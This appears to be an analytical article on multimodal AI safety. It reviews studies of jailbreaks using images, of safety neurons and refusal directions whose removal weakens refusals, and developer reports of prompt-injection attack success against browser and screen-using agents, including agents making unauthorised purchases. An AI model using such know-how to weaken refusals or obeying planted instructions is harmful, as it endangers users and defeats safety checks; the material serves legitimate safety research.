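If protection transfers well, a model that resists one kind of attack should do fairly well against the others. Ren and colleagues tested this in May 2025 on LLaVA-1.5, Llama 3.2 Vision, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5. They used four kinds of attack: altered images paired with AdvBench requests, FigStep's written requests, MM-SafetyBench's requests split between text and image, and SIUO's combinations of harmless parts. GPT-4o-mini judged each response three times.

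| May 2025, % of harmful requests answered in full | InternVL | Llama | LLaVA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pixels | 2 | 9 | 19 | 2 |
| Request written in the image | 22 | 4 | 48 | 60 |
| Request split between text and image | 75 | 3 | 63 | 72 |
| Danger only in the combination | 83 | 3 | 52 | 81 |

InternVL ties for best on altered pixels but is worst on the last two kinds, while LLaVA goes from worst to second best. The two models most resistant to altered pixels did worst on SIUO.

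Llama's low rates are misleading. On the last three kinds, it gave off-task responses 84% to 89% of the time, often because it mistook the question for a request to identify somebody. These responses are safe only by accident, so Ren and colleagues are right to count them separately from refusals.

The rankings are more consistent if only clear refusals are counted. InternVL then comes first on all four kinds of attack, with 97%, 52%, 20% and 6%, although its lead on SIUO is negligible. LLaVA's apparently good result on SIUO comes from partial refusals (19%) and off-task responses (25%). The main difference between the kinds of attack is therefore the overall refusal rate, which falls sharply for every model when the danger is less explicit.

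The good results on altered pixels also don't show that the newer encoders are stable. AdvBench requests are openly harmful, so a language model that recognises them can refuse them even if the encoder misreads the picture. The FigStep figures are also rough. They are all even percentages, which suggests a sample of only 50 requests, and some of those requests ask for ordinary medical, legal or financial advice that many people would want a model to give.

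Ren and colleagues' results don't support their suggestion that the ability to read text in images makes a model more resistant to such attacks. Qwen and InternVL both read the written requests accurately, yet Qwen answered 60% of them and InternVL 22%. LLaVA, which couldn't transcribe them, answered 48%.

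## Whether text and images use the same safety mechanism inside the model

Text-only safety tuning protected Qwen2-VL against dangerous pictures far better than it protected LLaVA-1.5. Researchers can't tell why from benchmark scores, so they have looked inside models for the parts that produce refusals, to see whether text and images activate the same ones.

### What each hypothesis predicts

If all refusals depend on one shared mechanism, strengthening it with text examples should also make a model refuse dangerous images more often, and disabling it should reduce refusals of both text and images. If refusals of images depend on separate cues, or on shallow ones such as the look of a particular data set, text tuning should do little to increase them.

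An intermediate possibility is that text and images share a safety mechanism, but information from an image reaches it in a form it doesn't respond to. Safety tuning on text would then carry over only to the extent that the model represents images in a similar way to text.

### How a unit counts as a safety neuron

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, published in August 2026, looks for the neurons responsible for safety behavior in ten open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer of the language model computes, and each model has about a million candidate neurons. Six of the models add an image encoder to a finished language model, and the developers of the other four describe them as natively multimodal.

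The search first compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered, and keeps the neurons whose values differ most. This step can't distinguish neurons involved in refusing from those involved in recognising harmful content, because every refused request in the comparison was harmful.

The second step tests cause. The researchers replace a neuron's value with its average on harmless requests while the model reads 250 harmful ones. They then measure D, the average drop in the probability that the response opens with a stock refusal phrase. The score for neuron n is

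Z_n = (D_n − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same drop for 300 control neurons from outside the candidate group. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if its effect stands out clearly from the controls, after a correction for testing many neurons at once.

When one neuron stops contributing, others can take over, so a single search misses these backups. The researchers therefore searched in three rounds, holding the neurons confirmed in earlier rounds at their average activations on harmless inputs. The rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL, and 64, 29 and 30 in Gemma 4. Because the count in Gemma 4 did not fall in the third round, further rounds would probably have found more.

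For images, the researchers paired every picture with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown, so only the picture could reveal the danger. The image search covered one more type of component than the text search, but it found only 0 to 9 neurons per model, compared with 48 to 130 for text.

### What happened when the neurons were silent

Holding a set of neurons at their average activations on harmless inputs shows how much the model's refusals depend on them. The table gives the change in the refusal rate, as judged by GPT-4o.

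| August 2026, change in refusals, percentage points | Text neurons silenced | Image neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out inputs from the search data, range | −33 to −9 | −40 to −3 |
| Inputs from other sources, range | −21 to −2 | −6 to +4 |
| Harmful typed request, average | −43 | +1 |
| Neutral question with harmful picture, average | −20 | +5 |

In the eight models that had image neurons, silencing them lowered refusals by a median of 17 points on pictures like those used to find the neurons. The effect nearly vanished on other image sets. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-VL, where silencing the single image neuron lowered refusals by 40 points on familiar pictures but did not lower them on new ones. One collection, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures used in the search, so the neuron may respond to something peculiar to that collection.

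The image neurons don't behave like a general mechanism for preventing harmful answers either. When a neutral question was paired with a new harmful picture, silencing these neurons made six of the eight models refuse more often. Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate rose from 56% to 80%.

The text neurons matter more for whether text and images share a mechanism. The search found them using text alone, but they accounted for about 30% of refusals when only the picture was harmful, compared with about 47% of refusals of harmful typed requests (both shares come from averages across all ten models). This is direct evidence that pictures partly use the same mechanism, although the paper stresses the difference between text and images.

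The overlap between the safety mechanisms for text and images varies a lot between models. In Qwen3.5-9B, silencing the text neurons lowered the refusal rate by 33 points on harmful pictures and only 8 points on harmful typed requests. In GLM-4.1V, it lowered the rate by 65 points on typed requests and did not change it on pictures, though the model had refused only 10% of the pictures beforehand.

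Written words in an image seem to trigger the safety mechanism for text more easily than pictured objects do. All ten models refused more often when the image showed the harmful request in writing instead of a harmful scene. InternVL3.5-8B's refusal rate, for example, rose from 58% to 89%. The comparison favours writing, because the purpose is explicit in a written request but often not in a scene, and because the researchers kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text.

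### Refusing and saying sorry

The search looks for changes in a response's opening words, so it can pick out neurons that affect how a model words its refusal but not whether it refuses. When the researchers silenced Gemma 4's text neurons on a separate set of harmful questions, the rate of stock refusal phrases fell by 23.5 points, but the rate of judged refusals fell by only two. The model mostly still refused, in different words. In other models the two measures moved together, so the neurons there probably do affect whether the model refuses.

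If text and images share only the last step of the safety mechanism, which produces the refusal, safety tuning on text could make a model refuse more readily without helping it recognise danger in an image.

### Image safety may be spread over many units

A search for single neurons can find only those with a noticeable individual effect. If refusals of harmful pictures depended on 500 neurons, each contributing a tenth of a percentage point, together they would account for 50 points, but none would stand out from the controls. The researchers accept this and say that by "diffuse" they don't mean absent.

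Gemma 4 is the best example because it gave stock refusals to more than 90% of the harmful pictures in the search, yet no image neuron passed the test. Something in the model that the test didn't identify must have produced those refusals. No image neuron passed in GLM-4.1V either, but it refused so few of the pictures that there was little to find.

The researchers also looked for a safety mechanism spread across many neurons by examining directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. They removed the directions that best separate harmful from harmless inputs and counted stock refusals. The effect on refusals hardly grew after five directions for text but kept growing up to 50 for images, so they conclude that image safety needs at least 50 directions.

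The paper's control weakens that conclusion. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing one image direction cut refusals by 30 points and removing 50 cut them by 53, but removing random directions also cut refusals, by 5 points for one and 25 for 50. Subtracting the random effect leaves 25 points for one image direction and 28 for 50, so the first direction accounts for almost all of the effect beyond chance. The other models have no such control. The text result is also less impressive than it sounds, since removing five directions cut Qwen2.5-VL's refusals by only five points, and those directions may have missed most of the text mechanism.

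*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of text refusal and finds a different direction for each, with a shared core and parts specific to the kind of request. Some differences between text and image refusals may therefore come from differences in the subjects of the requests.

### Where pictures and captions part

In tests by Xu and colleagues, older models avoided toxic responses to captions much more often than to the matching pictures. The researchers presented an explanation at ICLR in 2025. They converted each layer's internal state into word probabilities and looked for the first layer at which an apology word gained more probability than any other word. This identified a band of layers where refusals of text begin. CLIP, which can score how well a text fits an image, rated pictures and their captions as much more alike than their representations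 were in those layers.

CLIP is a poor baseline because it is trained directly to make matching images and captions similar, and because similarity scores from different models aren't on the same scale. Comparing each image's similarity to matching and mismatched captions within the same model would have been more informative.

The group also added the average representation of the caption to the representation of the picture. This made the models safer, especially in the layers where refusals begin, so the text mechanism can respond to information at the picture's position in the sequence. But the intervention more or less gives the model a caption, so the result doesn't show that poor alignment caused the original failures.

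Their proposed remedy, text-guided alignment (TGA), changes how a model learns to use images. Alongside the ordinary training loss, it minimises

Σⱼ { −cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) + log[1 + exp(cos(Rⱼ, Cⱼ) − cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ))] }.

Iⱼ, Cⱼ and Rⱼ are the average representations at layer j of the image, a caption for it and a related text from a large collection. The first term brings the image's representation closer to its caption's. The second penalises the model if the related text's representation is closer to the caption's than the image's is. Neither term requires examples of refusals.

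The model trained with TGA avoided a toxic response 21% of the time, averaged over seven kinds of toxic picture. LLaVA-1.6, built on the same language model, did so about 1% of the time. The language model alone avoided toxic responses to 34% of the captions, so TGA closed roughly 60% of the gap between LLaVA-1.6 and the language model. Accuracy on ordinary image tasks stayed about the same or improved slightly.

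This lends some support to the idea of a shared mechanism. But TGA can also look up a related text when it answers, and the collection it searches included 5,000 toxic texts, so some refusals may be responses to a text that described the danger in words. The group reports that TGA still did better than LLaVA-1.5 without the looked-up text. They also compared TGA with the unlearning method of Chakraborty and colleagues, which reached 13%. The label in their results suggests that they used the version trained on FigStep, which had done worse than unlearning on text in the original experiments. They did not test whether TGA makes a model refuse to describe harmless pictures.

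### Correcting the shift that images cause

More recent work supports the in-between hypothesis. In *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied three models that take images, audio and text. They calculated a refusal direction r, the average difference between harmful text requests the model refused and those it answered. They also calculated the drift g, the average difference between a request in another format and the same request as text. They then removed any part of g that lay along r.

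Inputs with more drift were harder to sort into refused and answered along r, and the models answered more of the harmful ones. Subtracting a multiple of the drift,

h′ = h − λg,

brought refusals back. Since g has no component along r, this doesn't add refusal directly at the layer where it is applied. Later layers moved towards refusal by themselves, and did so much more for harmful inputs than for harmless ones. It is hard to see why that would happen if images had an entirely separate mechanism.

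Too strong a correction damaged general ability, so the group's final method, ReGap, adjusts the strength to the input.

| May 2026, % of harmful inputs answered | Omni-SafetyBench images: before | After | MM-SafetyBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 82.1 | 17.1 | 76.8 | 14.2 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 86.4 | 30.6 | 69.8 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 83.8 | 48.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 |

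Guo and colleagues calculated the drift from another part of Omni-SafetyBench, so MM-SafetyBench is the better test of whether the correction generalises. The correction generalised to MM-SafetyBench for two of the models, but barely did for MiniCPM-o-4.5.

They also report that refusal directions calculated separately for each format are very similar, especially in the last layer. Similarity in the last layer is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, though, because that layer determines the next word, and most refusals open with similar words whatever the format of the request.

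Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, measured the overlap between a text refusal direction and the shift that an image causes. The cosine between them averaged 0.35 across five models and three layers in each, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This is far above chance but still far from 1. Harmless and harmful images also shifted the models in nearly the same direction, which means that much of the shift comes from the mere presence of an image. This may be why Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that even a blank picture could weaken refusals.

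Subtracting the shift in LLaVA-1.5-7B raised stock refusals from 16% to 62%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size changed nothing. Across all the models and layers, the average gain was 41 points when Yin and colleagues counted refusal phrases, but only 8 points when a language model judged the responses. The judge already counted 81% to 95% of the uncorrected responses as refusals because it accepted deflections and softer wording, so most of the apparent loss of safety came from models refusing without the stock phrases.

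### Changing the encoder layer

Refusals also depend on what the image encoder sends the language model. In *Layer-wise Alignment*, which first appeared in 2024, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) took image features from earlier layers of the encoder than the one used in training, and refusals varied with the layer. The picture was harmless and the typed request was harmful, so a text mechanism that ignored the picture would have given the same result whichever layer was used.

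On 100 test inputs, LLaVA-1.5 gave unsafe answers less often with features from later layers. The rate was 75% with features from the first eight layers, 70% with the middle eight and 49% with the last eight. The differences were much smaller on a set of requests from JailbreakV, where all three rates were between 48% and 54%.

Bachu and colleagues attribute this to safety training that covered features from only one layer, so the language model's refusals did not extend to features that looked different. Reinforcement learning with features from the other layers cut unsafe answers on the 100 inputs from an average of 65% to 38%. The explanation is plausible, but using the early layers also made the model worse at ordinary image questions. It answered only 25% of them correctly, compared with 74% when using the last eight layers.

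A user can't choose the encoder layer, so this is mainly a warning to developers who change the encoder to save time. Newer models may be less sensitive to strange image input. In the safety-neuron study, a picture of random noise lowered refusals of harmful typed requests by no more than about six points in any of the ten models.

### What interventions can show about cause

If silencing a neuron reduces refusals, the neuron contributed to them. This doesn't show that the neuron is necessary in general, since other parts of the model may have the same effect, or that it deals only with safety. Adding or swapping internal states provides weaker evidence. It shows that those states can influence the outcome, but the model may never produce them by itself.

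*From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* uses pairs of inputs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in one word or one part of the picture. It copies internal states between the two inputs while the model judges whether the combination of image and text is safe. In early layers, only states at the changed word or picture region affect the verdict. In later layers, only the state at the end of the input does. The switch happens at almost the same depth for both kinds of change: layers 45 and 44 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 19 and 18 of 28 in InternVL3-8B, and layer 26 of 48 for both in Gemma 3 12B.

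This fits separate early processing that feeds a shared final stage. It could also just reflect the depth at which these models settle on any yes-or-no answer. Yes-or-no questions about a neutral subject would be a useful control. The paper calculates one safety direction from the word changes and another from the picture changes, but doesn't test either on the other set, which would have been a more direct test of sharing than comparing depths. The swaps also cover only pairs that the model classified correctly, which for picture changes was 15 to 25 of the 60, so they reveal little about why models fail to detect danger in a picture.

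*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence that text and images use separate safety mechanisms. Its safety correction has a text part and an image part. In Qwen2.5-VL, leaving out the text part raised the success of JailBreakV attacks from 7% to 14%, and leaving out the image part raised the success of altered-pixel attacks from 5% to 46%. The two parts therefore protect against different attacks, but they may do so by correcting different inputs to the same mechanism.

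Most of these findings fit the idea that text and images partly share a safety mechanism, but that images trigger it unreliably. This would explain why text tuning carries over well in some models and badly in others. The link to tuning is still an inference, because none of these studies compares the mechanism in one model before and after text-only tuning. A direct test would be to silence a model's text neurons both before and after tuning it on text alone. If the tuning works through a shared mechanism, silencing them should reduce the model's refusals of harmful pictures more after tuning than before.

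## What developers report about images and misleading screens in current models

Most of the tuning experiments described so far used open models, so researchers could choose the training data and test each model before and after tuning. Outsiders can't do that with the commercial models most people use, so the main evidence about those models comes from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and safeguards.

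### A fixed image test near its ceiling

The vision section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes one test, which measures the share of safe responses to disallowed requests that combine text and images. OpenAI reports that Astra generally did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did worse on hateful content, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

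OpenAI has used this test since it introduced ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and older models already did very well on it. A third-party collection of results, Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, lists these scores:

| December 2025 listing, % safe | Hate | Extremism | Illicit content | Attack planning | Self-harm | Erotic content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
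| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 96.4 | 94.6 | 95.6 | 98.0 | 99.5 |
| o3 | 93.5 | 96.2 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5, main | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.6 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 96.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.4 |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, averaged 97%, which leaves newer models little room to show improvement. The test is probably much easier than SIUO, where no model tested in 2024 came close to 97%. OpenAI's card includes no example requests, so outsiders can't check for visual leakage either.

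The card also covers some of the same harms, such as extremism, in conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. OpenAI chose these cases because its existing models handled them badly, and they are not text versions of the image requests. Comparing the two sets of scores therefore would not show how well safety on text carries over to images.

The image test contains only disallowed requests, so it can't measure how often the model refuses harmless ones. OpenAI tests for over-refusal separately, using legitimate requests about sensitive topics, and reports that Astra refuses fewer of them than earlier models. OpenAI gives no separate result for harmless requests with images.

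### Instructions planted on a screen

Developers publish far more about prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions for an agent to follow. The user types the instruction in a direct injection, while an indirect injection puts it in something the agent reads while working, such as a web page or an email. Some of the developers' tests use an adaptive attacker, which revises its attack after seeing how the model responded.

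Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate attack results for different settings. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 attacks succeeded in a coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical screen and reasoned before acting, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time.

This suggests that resistance learned on text does not carry over to screens, but the images may not be the cause, because the settings also differ in what the agent can do and where an attacker can place the instruction. A better test would give the agent the same page once as text and once as a screenshot.

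Single-attempt success rates also understate the risk, because an attacker can keep trying. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.6 through the graphical screen succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost always succeed within 30. The 78.6% figure therefore suggests that nearly every attempt failed in some scenarios, while attacks succeeded easily in others.

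Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, showed a similar pattern in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives prompt injection success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached about 99% by the hundredth.

Newer models do much better. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the largest gains over Opus 4.8 in its safety tests for agents were in resistance to prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful browser attacks in 129 scenarios. On Gray Swan's broader test, attackers' success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet, zero successes would be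 consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2%. Attackers can also look for scenarios that Anthropic didn't think of.

OpenAI tested a less obvious form of planted text. It gave agents a browsing task with no internet access but with a simulated message board that contained improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them 52% of the time. Astra interacted with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released later in September, followed them in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol on the same types of data as Astra, so one couldn't have predicted the result from the types of training data alone.

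### What the model resists and what safeguards stop

A low attack success rate can come from the model itself or from safeguards added around it, and only the model's own resistance can show that tuning worked. Anthropic separated the two in tests of its browser agent in late 2025, using an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment.

| Late 2025, % of attacks that succeeded | Model only | With old safeguards | With improved safeguards |
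|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The improved safeguards stopped more than 80% of the attacks that would have worked on Opus 4.5 alone. They made a larger difference than the choice of model. Judged by the last column alone, the four models would seem about equally resistant.

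These percentages are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, so they look much lower than the share of environments in which at least one attack worked. An environment where one attack in 100 succeeds adds very little to the first figure, but it counts fully as a failure in the second.

Safeguards helped less in the Opus 4.6 test on a graphical screen, where they lowered attackers' success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a relative reduction of 27%. For Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports that attackers hijacked the browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards. The zero for Opus 5 is for Anthropic's own software, so safeguards may account for part of the drop from 31%.

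OpenAI reports that on Gray Swan's test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says Astra had its safeguards enabled but doesn't say whether GPT-5.6 Sol did. The result also combines coding, tool use and computer use, so it doesn't measure on-screen attacks separately.

A written policy can protect an agent too. OpenAI tested its models in workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, which can mislead an agent even without an attacker. Without further guidance, the older GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, 18.8% of the time, and Astra did so 3.4% of the time. A policy about when to ask the user for confirmation lowered the rates to 8.0% and 3.0%, reductions of 57% and about 12%. Astra's rate was low even without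 the policy, so most of its improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol must come from the model itself. This is probably the clearest evidence in the card that training made the model more careful on a computer. However, OpenAI had trained Astra to follow such a policy, so the tests aren't far from its training.

### Testing with an attacker that wasn't used in training

OpenAI both trains and tests its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for planted instructions the models will follow. The share of indirect attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, a 94% drop in failures. Because training and testing use the same attacker, these figures measure resistance to a kind of attack the model already knows.

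Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks come from outside OpenAI. The failure rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a 69% reduction, and dividing this by 94% gives a transfer ratio of about 0.73.

That number would be unreliable even without the uncertainty about safeguards. The GPT-Red rate is an average over single queries, whereas Gray Swan's covers 15 attempts. The two models also differ in much more than their training against GPT-Red, and Astra's training may have included attacks like Gray Swan's. Gray Swan had collected its attacks by April 2026, so they are a fixed set that nobody had adapted to Astra.

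OpenAI tests transfer more directly with jailbreaks. Half of the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. Across both halves, Astra resisted 97.3% of the prompts about high-risk biology and 91.5% of those about cybersecurity, so the new attacker succeeded at most about 5% of the time on biology and 17% on cybersecurity. Astra also improved on earlier models against attackers that hold longer conversations and adjust their strategy. OpenAI hadn't trained on these attackers either, and describes them as quite different from the ones it had used.

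This is good evidence that resistance can carry over to a new attacker. The size of the improvement is less informative, because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted only 5.8% of the biology prompts and 59.0% of the cybersecurity prompts, but as with MUB's questions, selecting prompts this way makes the older models look worse. OpenAI mentions no images in these jailbreak tests, and a new attacker is a smaller change than a new deception category.

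The gains may not carry over to later models without further work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance had worsened and that it adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. If the adjustment made the models stricter, it may also have increased over-refusal.

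### Harmless text that looks suspicious

Tests of planted instructions also need to include harmless text that looks similar, because an agent should change what it does in response to some on-screen text, such as a notice that a form has moved or a colleague's email correcting an address.

OpenAI's tests of dots, always-on agents built on Astra, come close to this. In each run, an agent received 500 simulated emails, of which 334 were harmless and 166 were attacks by a version of GPT-Red. No attack succeeded in any of the 100 runs. In a second test, where the attacker kept refining a single email, none of 2,638 attempts succeeded.

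These are strong results against a capable attacker, though its emails may have resembled Astra's training data. They don't show how the agents handled the harmless emails. OpenAI notes that in the runs it inspected, the agents often flagged suspicious requests, withheld risky actions and checked with the user. That is sensible during an attack, but if an agent does the same for a large share of ordinary mail, the user will probably start approving requests without reading them.

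In another test of dots, notifications encouraged the agent to draw unsupported conclusions or take inappropriate actions, similar to the wrong hints that Dang and colleagues used. OpenAI observed no misaligned behaviour in 151 tasks. As with the hints, accurate notifications would be a useful control.

### Independent tests

Developers choose which of their own tests to publish, so outside tests are a useful check. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (January 2026) tested models from late 2025 on text alone and on combinations of text and images. Safety fell substantially for all of them under adversarial testing, despite strong results on standard benchmarks. This supports the suspicion that a score near 100% on a fixed image test poorly predicts how a model will handle inputs built to deceive it. However, the models are a generation or more behind Astra and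 Opus 5, so they may not represent current systems.

Results for newer models are mixed. Claude Opus 5.5 did well on Barrios and Barrios's corrected pairs, a small set that includes harmless counterparts, which OpenAI's image test lacks. But GPT-5.4 failed to correct most of the false assumptions in Ma and colleagues' test. OpenAI's image test would not detect this weakness, because it covers only harmful requests. An early-2026 card from Anthropic has a section on false premises, but that section is among the card's tests of factual honesty.

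Published results also vary a lot between companies. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found prompt-injection tests in four settings for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, in one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and in none for Google's Gemini 3 models. Google DeepMind updated its card for the newer Gemini 4 Argon in October, so the comparison doesn't describe Google's current reporting.

### Undisclosed training data

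A good score is evidence of transfer only if we know that the training left out the kind of input being tested. OpenAI discloses that it trained Astra against GPT-Red and taught the model to recognise prompt injection. Astra's high scores on tests with planted instructions are therefore mostly evidence that training on a kind of deception protects against that kind.

The card is much vaguer about images. It describes the training data as diverse datasets, filtered partly to reduce personal information, and says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason about safety rules. It doesn't list the deception categories used in training, so it is unclear whether they included harmful requests written in images, altered pixels or dangerous combinations of image and text. OpenAI has also published a summary of Astra's training content under the EU AI Act, but it describes sources such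 as web crawling and data from partners only in general terms, which doesn't show whether OpenAI paired any of the images with deceptive questions.

The image test may have influenced Astra's training. It was more than a year old when Astra came out, and a developer that repeatedly tests its models on the same requests tends to fix the failures it finds, even without training on those exact requests. OpenAI states that it finished training Astra before building some of its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, but it doesn't say this about the image test.

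Developers have reason to keep some of this private, since a detailed list of training attacks could help someone find attacks the training didn't cover. They could still publish the broad categories without the examples. OpenAI already excludes whole attackers from training to test its models on them. It could exclude a category of deception in the same way, perhaps in a smaller, unreleased model, and report the results for text and images separately.
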